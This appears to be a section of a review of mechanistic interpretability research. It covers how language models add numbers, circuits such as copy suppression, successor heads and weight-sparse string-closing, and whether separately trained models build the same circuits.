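In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found two parallel pathways for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit. The second pathway behaves like a lookup table. For example, one feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours answers ending in 5.

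For 37 + 48, a similar entry for 7 and 8 would narrow the answer to numbers ending in 5, such as 75, 85 and 95. The other pathway then only has to be accurate to within about five. This resembles both earlier accounts, since a range and a last digit are typical heuristics, and the line and the circle of period 10 also provide them.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose a finer division, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They scored every MLP neuron by how well its activity distinguishes the digit pairs at one position, such as 7 + 1 in the units of 347 + 231. They then ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 with the units neurons set to their values from 261 + 512 = 773. If the groups are independent, only the units digit should change, making the answer 573.

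In Llama-3-8B, swapping the units neurons changed the answer to exactly the predicted one in 51% of additions, compared with 33% for the tens neurons and 68.5% for the hundreds neurons. In Llama-3-70B, the rates were between 15% and 33.5%. The swaps also had some effect on other digits. Swapping the units neurons in Llama-3-8B raised the probability of the predicted answer by 31 percentage points, but also raised the probability of an answer with both the units and the tens swapped by 11 points.

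The groups are also far larger than the other circuits for addition. About 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer belonged to one of the groups, compared with 1.5% in Nikankin and colleagues' circuit. Replacing so many neurons is an imprecise test, and a smaller subset of each group may account for most of its effect.

None of these sums involved a carry, so Baeumel and colleagues tested carries separately. They copied the activations of the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units add up to 12, into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new last digit but the old tens digit, and much less towards 582, which includes the carry. The units neurons therefore don't seem to pass on the carry.

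We would expect this on the helix account, because the circle of period 10 gives the last digit and other parts of the helix give the size of the number. A model that really added column by column would need a separate component for carries. Baeumel and colleagues think such a component is likely to exist but didn't identify one.

They also suggest that many heuristic neurons are fragments of digit circuits. In a small sample, a neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results between 900 and 999 belonged to the hundreds group.

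Some models, including Gemma 2 9B, read and write numbers one digit at a time, so they can produce the hundreds digit first and compute the others later. Baeumel and colleagues examined Gemma as it was about to produce the hundreds digit. They found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller group for the tens that was active more briefly, and none for the units. The tens neurons may detect a carry into the hundreds.

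### When does the answer appear?

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to find where different kinds of information become readable at the final position. The probes could detect the form of the problem, such as whether the two numbers are equal, by layer 14. Probes for carries and the sum reached nearly 100% accuracy around layer 19, while probes for the individual digits of the answer reached high, stable accuracy only after about layer 28. When Yan converted each layer's vector directly into a prediction, the right answer first ranked top between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

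Yan interprets this as a sequence in which the model recognises the problem, computes carries and the sum, works out the digits and then prepares the output. The order of the last stages is less certain than this suggests, because the probes for the sum chose among ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit. Their success at layer 19 shows that the model has information about the last digit by then, but doesn't show that it computes the complete sum before the digits.

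Probes also can't show whether the model uses the information they detect. A probe could detect a carry by comparing the last digits of the two numbers, even if the model never computes carries. The timing does agree with the swapping experiments in Llama-3.1-8B, which showed that the sum appears in layer 18.

A similar order appears in GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, converted the residual stream into predictions after every attention and MLP step. The numbers to be added appeared as top predictions only after attention steps, around layer 21 on average. For larger sums, the right answer appeared around layers 35–40 of 44. GPT-2 XL, which can't do these sums, showed no such split in roles between attention and MLPs.

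### Symbols, word problems and code

If a model has a general circuit for addition, it should use the same circuit for "37+48=", a line of Python and a story about apples. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the most important neurons for each format and kept those on all three lists.

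The overlap between the lists was largest when they contained the top 50–100 neurons per layer, and it shrank as Naganna and colleagues added less important ones. For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons recovered nearly all of the model's performance when the lists had 100–500 neurons per layer. Performance fell rapidly when the shared neurons were ablated, but changed little when random ones were. The attention heads and the first half of the network worked normally throughout, so the results apply only to the later layers, which do the calculation.

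Naganna and colleagues then looked at sums that Llama-3-8B got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With lists of about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the addition failures, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that such failures come from different activity in the same circuit rather than from a different circuit. The result shows that the final layers can use the shared neurons' output whatever the format. It is weaker evidence about why the model failed, because the activity copied from the successful run probably already contained the answer. The original fault could be in an earlier step, such as picking out the numbers from the story.

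The shared neurons didn't always have the same role in each format. For addition, 53.9% of them had exactly the same set of heuristic labels in all three formats. The average overlap between a neuron's labels in two formats was 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the others had partly overlapping labels.

New symbols seem to be a harder test than new sentences. Yan cites earlier experiments in which language models that added ordinary numbers well did poorly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits. An addition rule should still work after this change if the model also has a table that gives each symbol its number. Failure could mean that the adding neurons depend on familiar tokens, or only that the model can't apply a new table before it adds.

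### How close is this to the small networks?

The small networks in the previous section learned to add modulo a prime such as 113. Their procedure corresponds to the large models' at most steps:

| Step | Small networks | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the numbers | a few circles, with frequencies that vary by training run | circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus a line |
| Bring them together | attention in one layer | a few heads in the middle layers |
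| Combine them | one MLP layer | MLPs in layers 14–18 of GPT-J; a key group of neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B |
| Produce the answer | cosines that feed directly into the logits | several more MLP layers |

The circles are the clearest similarity between the toy model and large models, but they have a different purpose in each. In addition modulo 113, the answer wraps around, so every circle the network can use fits the task. In ordinary addition, wrapping loses information. A circle of period 10 keeps only the last digit, so a large model also needs a longer period or a line to determine the size of the answer. Its periods come from the decimal system, a human convention.

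The inputs to the adding neurons are also similar. In the two-layer network that looks up variables before it adds, Exoo and colleagues tested whether each neuron's input is a sum of one wave for each number:

$$\cos\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k}{N}n + \alpha_k\Big) + \cos\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k}{N}m + \beta_k\Big)$$

Here $n$ and $m$ are the two numbers, $N$ is the modulus and $k$ is the frequency. The formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's neurons also has a wave for each number, but it includes linear terms and waves in $a+b$ as well. Later layers can use the waves in $a+b$ because earlier layers have already computed the sum.

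Researchers have worked out how the neurons in some small networks combine the circular representations of two numbers into one for their sum. Nobody has given a comparable derivation for a large model, so large models could still do this step differently.

Large language models also seem to learn addition differently from the small networks. The small networks memorised answers first, while a general procedure gradually formed alongside the memorisation and then replaced it. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, when it first added reasonably well, to step 143,000. The finished model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually, and at each stage those already present accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution of all the heuristic neurons. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, though they didn't examine the model before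 step 23,000.

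## Which other simple procedures have been found?

Researchers have also found circuits that count upwards, compare years, look up who has what, decide where a line should end, follow nested patterns and stop a model from repeating a word. They have explained one of these circuits across ordinary text, but have seen several others only in a single model or on a narrow set of prompts. OpenAI has trained models to have small, readable circuits, although a replication casts doubt on whether the models really use those circuits.

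### Suppressing a repeated word

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) shows that if GPT-2 small is about to predict a token that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 lowers that token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the model's early layers predict "love". Head 10.7 then lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

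The head's query at "and" comes from the prediction forming in the residual stream, and its keys come from the earlier tokens. When that prediction is "love", the head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit of the token it attends to. The weights support both steps. A query that encoded the prediction of a token matched that token's own key best for 95.7% of the vocabulary, and attending to a token put it among the ten tokens whose logits fell most for 84.7%.

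McDougall and colleagues then tested the rule on ordinary web text rather than on prompts chosen for one task. They restricted the head so that it could respond only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and could do nothing except lower the scores of those tokens. They compared this restricted head with a fully ablated one:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

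$D$ measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. By this measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the logits.

Head 10.7 is also one of the two negative name movers in the circuit that chooses between Mary and John. It lowers the score of the correct name because the name movers have copied that name. On repeated random tokens, it opposed copying more strongly than any other head tested, so the rule largely passes the renaming test. McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in Pythia models, but they didn't work out the mechanism in those models. They also don't know why copy suppression heads form. One possibility is that the heads make a model less overconfident.

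### Counting up and comparing years

A successor head turns a token from an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found that the first MLP layer produces a vector that encodes the token's place in its series, and that the head's output-value matrix converts this vector into a higher logit for the next item.

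The test applied these weights to tokens from eight lists, including numbers, days, months and letters. To count as a successor head, a head had to score the right successor above every other item in the list for more than half of the tokens. Such heads appeared in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters.

In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues found ten features that correspond to last digits. The feature for 2 is active for "2", "32", "second" and "February". When they took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5 and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth". Such edits worked in 53% of cases for months and 89% for the numbers 20 to 29 when the new digit was larger than the old one. They mostly failed when it was smaller, because the head generally favours later items over earlier ones. For the numbers 20 to 29, two thirds of the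 edits to a smaller digit gave a result ten too high. The edits didn't work at all for days or letters, so the features are only part of the mechanism.

The last-digit features resemble the circles of period 10 that large models use for addition. Succession is also algorithmic in the same sense as addition, since a table of each token's place in a series is enough to state the rule. But succession accounted for only about 38% of how much Pythia-1.4B's successor head improved predictions on ordinary text. The head also helped to predict acronyms.

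*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) suggests that the mechanism may vary between models. Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE all continued ordered series correctly 76–81% of the time. In the two OLMo models, the leading candidates for successor heads gave at least 78% of their attention to the latest item in the series. In Pythia 1B, the leading candidate gave 91% to the token before that item. But the search may have picked the wrong head in Pythia, because it selected heads by where they attend, while Gould and colleagues tested what a head's weights do to a token.

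A related circuit in GPT-2 small compares years. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model favours endings above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found that attention heads carry the "32" to the final position, where MLPs in the last layers raise the logits of larger two-digit numbers. On its own, the circuit kept roughly 90% of the model's preference for later years.

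### Looking up who has what

To continue "Ann lives in Peru. Bob lives in France. Ann lives in", a model has to identify the country paired with Ann. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this by adding matching vectors, called binding IDs, to each entity and its attribute. "Ann" and "Peru" would share one ID, and "Bob" and "France" another. Swapping the IDs made models answer as if the entities had swapped attributes. Every sufficiently large model tested in the Pythia and LLaMA families used binding IDs.

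Small networks can bind an entity to its attribute more directly, by storing the entity's name with the attribute. The two-layer network that looks up variables before adding them copies each variable's name to the number assigned to it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar two-step circuit in a small model trained on Python code. The model must track whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

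The variable had the same name in every example, so this experiment doesn't show that the circuit would work for other names. It also isn't clear how closely the two methods are related, because the small networks use the name itself as the label, while a binding ID is a separate label attached to both the entity and its attribute.

### Deciding where a line ends

In text with a fixed line width, a new line starts when the next word wouldn't fit. Suppose lines hold 40 characters and the current one has 34. A space and "telephone" would bring it to 44, so a language model should predict a line break. This is difficult because the model receives tokens, not characters, and has to infer the width from earlier lines.

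*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in fixed-width text. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens in the line and represents the total as a position along a curve in the residual stream. Attention heads compare this curve with a similar one for the line width to find the space left. Later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. Interventions on these representations supported this account, and the researchers found character sequences that disrupt the count. The rule is algorithmic because it needs only a table of token lengths, although the model's representation of length is much more complex than a simple counter.

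### Following nested repetition

An induction head that matches only the current token has trouble when that token has been followed by several others in the context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* studies this with chunks of random tokens, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", that recur in random order. In the second chunk, c is followed by a, but in the third it is followed by b. The model therefore has to copy what followed the current token in an earlier occurrence of the same chunk. In a harder version, the chunks themselves form larger recurring groups.

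Models relied on their induction heads for this task. Those in early layers attended to any token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. As the sequence went on, several in later layers learned to attend to the tokens that fit the context.

These later heads depend on other heads, which the researchers call context-matching heads, to pass on information about preceding tokens. Probes trained on the output of several such heads could detect with over 90% accuracy whether a chunk was of the same kind as the one before it. When the researchers ablated a single context-matching head in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its ability to pick out the ones in the right kind of chunk.

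Surprisingly, the ablated head attended only to the previous token. The proposed explanation is that a chain of such heads can carry information from further back, because each one copies what earlier heads have collected. The ablation shows that this head supplies context, but doesn't test the whole chain.

### Training a model to have small circuits

All the circuits above come from dense models, except for the one that tracks a variable's type. In a dense model, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron connects to every part of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually increased the proportion of zeros, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in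 the sparsest models. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero at each point where they measured them.

Each neuron in a sparse model can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, so the model can't easily spread one concept over many channels. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. They divided the model into very small parts, called nodes, such as single neurons or single channels of an attention head. Each node received a switch. Switching a node off replaced its activity with its average over the training data. The researchers then left the model's weights alone and trained only the switches, to minimise

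$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes left on}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ favours a smaller circuit. The target was usually the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15 nats, which typically gives the right token a probability of about 86% ($e^{-0.15}$). The circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one that predicted its training text equally well. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance.

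### Closing a string with the right quotation mark

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has only 12 nodes and 9 connections.

An early MLP layer computes two signals from the opening token. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query is constant, so at the end of the string the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

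For example, suppose the head gives the opening mark 0.9 of its attention, and the second signal is +2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one. The head then adds +1.8 or −1.8 at the final position, and the model predicts a double mark if the number is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the whole, unpruned model would treat long nested lists as if they weren't nested. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability.

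They also trained a sparse model together with a small dense one and learned "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. This is preliminary evidence that the dense model represents the same information, but it doesn't show that the rest of the circuit is the same.

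### Do pruned circuits show what the model computes?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the method with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker and less consistent advantage on the third. But four further tests suggest that pruning can produce a circuit that the original model doesn't use:

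- **A nonsense task.** Drori pruned a model to continue sentences such as "when leo went to the woods," with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the correct pronoun.
- **Missing attention.** In the original model, one head attended strongly to the name when choosing a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token.
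- **Changed roles.** One node was active for male names in the original model but responded to female names after pruning.
- **Wrong generalisation.** In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned on sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the opposite gender to the second name also works. Many of the resulting circuits used this wrong rule and failed when both names had the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun 81% of the time in such sentences.

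An important difference between the methods is that Drori set inactive nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori accepts that using averages may give more faithful circuits, although the pronoun circuit then needed about 100 nodes. Drori concludes that the problem lies in the pruning method and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile.

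One commenter on Drori's post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, because their own group had generally found the opposite. Another suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to ablate. A circuit would then have to work under many combinations of ablations, not just a convenient one.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't meet the strictest standards. They argued that ablating irrelevant nodes should harm performance much more often than it helps. The nonsense task weakens this argument, because pruning on that task produced a behaviour the original model had no reason to learn. The 16-fold difference in size therefore needs to be confirmed with a stricter test. The bracket circuit has better support, because it correctly predicted an error in the unpruned model.

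Other researchers have tried to get sparse circuits from existing models without retraining them. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a dense weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each intermediate unit then reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. On tasks including greater-than and choosing a name, the resulting circuits typically had fewer connections than those from rival methods at the same level of performance. The method ranks units by their estimated effect on the task instead of training switches to produce the right answer, so it is less able to assemble a new circuit. It still relies on averages for the units it removes.

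Deleting weights from a trained model may not make its circuits simpler. In vision transformers, *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that this tended to make circuits slightly larger.

### Which procedures have a toy version?

| Procedure | Where researchers found it | Toy-model counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression | GPT-2 small in detail; signs in GPT-2 medium and Pythia | none identified |
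| Succession | GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 | none identified |
| Greater-than for years | GPT-2 small | none identified |
| Binding | Pythia and LLaMA | variable lookup in small networks |
| Line breaks | Claude 3.5 Haiku | none identified |
| Nested repetition | seven open models from several families | matching several previous tokens in two-layer models |
| Closing a string | a small weight-sparse model | the circuit itself comes from a toy model |

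The procedure for nested repetition has the closest counterpart in toy models. The two-layer models trained on Markov chains also compare several preceding tokens before they copy, and *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* cites similar heads in models that other researchers trained on artificial languages. However, the larger models seem to pass the context to the induction head through several layers, while the two-layer models collect it in a single layer.

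## Do separately trained models build the same circuits?

Training starts from random weights, so two runs with the same architecture and data produce different networks. Universality is the claim that these networks still learn the same features and circuits. If the claim is true, researchers who work out a circuit in one model also learn something about models they haven't examined. Otherwise, they have to start again with each new model.

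Two models that both complete "Aunt Sally laughed, then Aunt" could be the same in four respects, and the evidence differs for each:

| What they could share | In this example | Is it shared? |
|---|---|---|
| The task | both predict "Sally" | usually, for simple tasks and capable models |
| The algorithm | both find the earlier "Aunt" and copy what followed | probably for copying; less clear for harder tasks |
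| The kinds of component | both use a previous-token head and an induction head | often, but their importance varies |
| The exact places | both use, say, the fifth head in layer 5 | rarely |

### One algorithm with many versions

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested universality on a family of tasks that includes modular addition. The networks received two operations, $a$ and $b$, from a mathematical group and had to name the single operation that has the same effect as the two combined. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. For example, turning a clock forward 9 hours and then 5 hours has the same effect as turning it forward 2 hours. The 120 ways to reorder five cards also form a group, and doing one reordering after another always gives one of the same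 120.

The proposed algorithm represents each operation by a matrix $\rho$, chosen so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by

$$\text{score}(c) = \text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. No candidate scores higher than the right answer. For a clock, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is the formula for modular addition again, apart from the factor of 2. Each frequency corresponds to a different set of matrices, called a representation.

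For the five cards, the simplest useful representation is a single number, 1 or −1, depending on whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. Another uses 4 × 4 matrices. Its score works out as the number of cards that a candidate puts in the same place as the right answer does, minus one. With equal weights, the two scores add up like this:

| Candidate | Even-or-odd score | Card-matching score | Sum |
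|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Right except that two cards are swapped | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Right except that three cards are rotated | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The even-or-odd score is the same for the right answer and 59 wrong ones, but adding it increases the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer from 2 to 3.

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, these two representations explained 85% of the variance in the logits. Removing both made the network worse than random guessing, while removing everything else did not hurt its performance. As with modular addition, there is less evidence about how the neurons do the multiplication.

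The researchers then trained 50 networks on the card task from different random weights. Most learned these two representations, but some learned others or more than two. The networks didn't always learn simpler representations over more complex ones. Across seven groups and two architectures, every network used some version of the algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that networks share a principle but the details of how they implement it are partly arbitrary. Their results count against strong universality, which would require the same features and circuits every time.

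Whether even weak universality holds depends on how coarsely we describe the algorithm. For example, researchers who studied modular addition disagreed about whether Clock and Pizza are two procedures or versions of one.

### The same heads at the same time, but in different layers

In language models, which head performs which function is often arbitrary. Head numbers within a layer have no meaning, because swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change what the model computes. Researchers comparing models can therefore only ask whether a similar head forms, when it forms, and in which layer.

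Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied previous-token heads in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each. The heads consistently formed around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve for all sizes and runs explained 95% of the variance in the strongest previous-token attention over training. The layer where the heads formed was less predictable, and in the smallest model it was layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the results don't establish that the heads have the same effect on predictions across models.

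Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared every head instead of one kind. They trained 26 versions of small GPT-style models, repeating each run 50 times for models with two to eight layers and five times for models with 12. For each head $h$ in one run, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other run and averaged the similarities:

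$$S(h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\ \max_{j}\ \text{sim}(h, j_n)$$

$N$ is the number of runs, $j_n$ is a head in run $n$, and "sim" is the average cosine similarity between the two heads' attention patterns on 100 prompts. Identical patterns score 1. In an eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth.

The middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models and on longer prompts. This is a problem for circuit research because GPT-2 small's best-known induction heads are in its middle layers. Training with AdamW, a common optimizer that applies weight decay separately from the gradient update, made heads in the deeper models more stable without noticeably changing how well the models predicted text.

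The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads, although Bali and colleagues measured it with a different index. If it is more stable, separately trained models could carry similar information while dividing the computation differently among their heads. The head score also doesn't measure what each head copies, so two heads can match closely and still do different things.

Differences between runs can be large even on a single task. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on children's stories. Some passages contained a secret code that the model later had to repeat, and all six runs learned to do this. In one run, ablating four heads in the first layer reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%. In the other five runs, the paper's method picked out heads in the last three layers.

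Xu also took the heads identified in one run and removed the heads at the same positions in another. Removing heads at the positions of the second run's late heads had no effect on the first run. But removing heads at the positions of the first run's four early heads reduced the second run's accuracy from 53% to 25%, about as much as removing the heads identified in the second run itself. Xu concludes that the two runs share the early heads, although a summary chart in the same work shows no effect between runs. The conclusion is doubtful because heads at the same position in different runs have no special connection. The control for the second run also used random heads from late layers, so it doesn't rule out that removing any four heads from the first layer might have done similar damage.

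Only a few MLP neurons have close counterparts in other runs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 small. They called a neuron universal if its activity correlated much more strongly with some neuron in another copy than with random mixtures of that copy's neurons. Three quarters of the way through training, about 5.7% of neurons qualified. They report that ablating these neurons changed the model's predictions far more than ablating all the others. That would be surprising, since the others are about 94% of the total, and it needs confirmation.

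### Similar heads with different importance

Two models can contain the same kinds of head and depend on them to different degrees. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* compares how three models choose between Mary and John. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when Xu ablated each group of heads:

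| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |

Each model seems to depend most on a different kind of head, but two further results suggest that the models have more in common. In OLMoE, ablating the S-inhibition heads reduced the logit difference between the names from 3.95 to 0.95, though it didn't reduce accuracy. In Pythia, ablating the name movers alone did no harm, but ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads made the wrong name more likely than the right one. So the name movers do contribute in Pythia, but other heads can compensate for their loss.

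The accuracy figures also count any word other than the right name as a mistake. OLMoE nearly always ranked the right name above the wrong one, but in about 41% of sentences it ranked some other word above both. Ablating its previous-token heads may have raised accuracy mainly by making the model more likely to output a name at all.

A smaller GPT-2 model in the same study gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one only 57% of the time, compared with 99.3% for GPT-2 small in the original research. Xu's other study uses a reproduction of GPT-2 trained on different text, which may explain the gap. If so, two models with almost the same architecture can differ in whether they solve the task.

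For programming concepts, two models agreed about which ones get their own neurons but not about where in the network those neurons are. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts. For a "for" loop, Wilam found the set $A$ of neurons that were active in every prompt with such a loop, and the set $B$ that were active when the word "for" appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. The concept's score was

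$$\frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|},$$

the share of the loop neurons that didn't also respond to the word alone.

The concepts ranked similarly in Qwen and DeepSeek, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the concept-specific neurons were most prominent around layers 17–19 in Qwen and layers 6–7 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that models represent the same things but organise them differently. Two models are too few to establish whether architecture, data or chance causes the difference. Wilam also used the same activity cutoff for both models, which could shift where a model's concepts seem to be if its neurons are typically more active in certain layers.

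### Do larger models need larger circuits?

Xu counted induction heads in models with 124 million to 1 billion active parameters. A head qualified if it gave the token after an earlier copy of the current token at least 50 times as much attention as that token would get if attention were spread evenly.

| Model | Attention heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (reproduction), 124M | 144 | 3–6 |
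| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 |
| OLMoE, 1B active | 256 | 4 |

Ablating the induction heads nearly eliminated correct answers on a test with random tokens. Two heads accounted for nearly all of this effect in OLMo, while in Pythia 1B it took ablating 11 heads to bring accuracy to zero. The number of induction heads didn't rise steadily with model size, but the count depends on the cutoff used to classify them.

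The test has weaknesses. Apart from the GPT-2 reproduction, the models in the table got only 1–5% of the answers right before ablation. Ablating one random set of heads in Pythia 1B raised its accuracy from 4% to 36%, so removing heads can change the score for reasons other than lost induction.

Once these heads have formed, further training on similar text doesn't seem to move them. When the GPT-2 reproduction continued training on a different collection of English web pages, the same five heads met the cutoff before and after. (Models that keep their attention layers when researchers replace their vocabulary also inherit the positions of their induction heads.)

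In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the design of attention matters more than model size. Pythia gives each head its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share them. Venkatesh ablated heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model lost 80% of its performance on a task. For induction, this meant removing 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, but only two to six in Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For choosing a name, it meant removing two to five heads in Pythia and one in Qwen.

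These counts may not be comparable, because six or seven heads share each set of keys and values in these Qwen models, and ablating one set affects every head that shares it. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive head was also in the first layer, both for choosing names and for recalling facts. That head might do general processing that every task needs. In OLMo 1B, for example, ablating five random first-layer heads reduced accuracy at continuing a series by an average of 58 points. Venkatesh's control, a random head from a middle layer, doesn't rule this out. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and methods.

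Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, but other results contradict this. Xu reduced the same model's accuracy on random tokens from 4.7% to 0.05% by ablating two heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could continue repeated sequences with at least 92.9% accuracy.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges and colleagues tracked several circuits, including the one for choosing a name, in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters as they trained on 300 billion tokens. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the algorithms stayed stable while the individual components changed. A stable circuit can still become less important, for example when function vector heads account for more of few-shot learning in larger models.

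There is less evidence from much larger models. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues tested circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Venkatesh describes the results as mixed, because the usual methods still worked but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found represented.

Models without attention would be a harder test of universality. State-space models such as Mamba carry a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. They can't contain induction heads in the usual sense, but they could still use the same algorithm. Bali and colleagues cite work by Michaelov and colleagues, who trained Mamba models alongside transformers and found that both went through similar phases of behaviour. This suggests that the two architectures learn similar tasks in a similar order, but they could do so with different algorithms.

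### Can several circuits pass the same tests?

Comparing circuits between models makes sense only if researchers have found the circuits the models actually use. The identifiability objection is that different circuits, or different explanations of one circuit, can pass the same tests.

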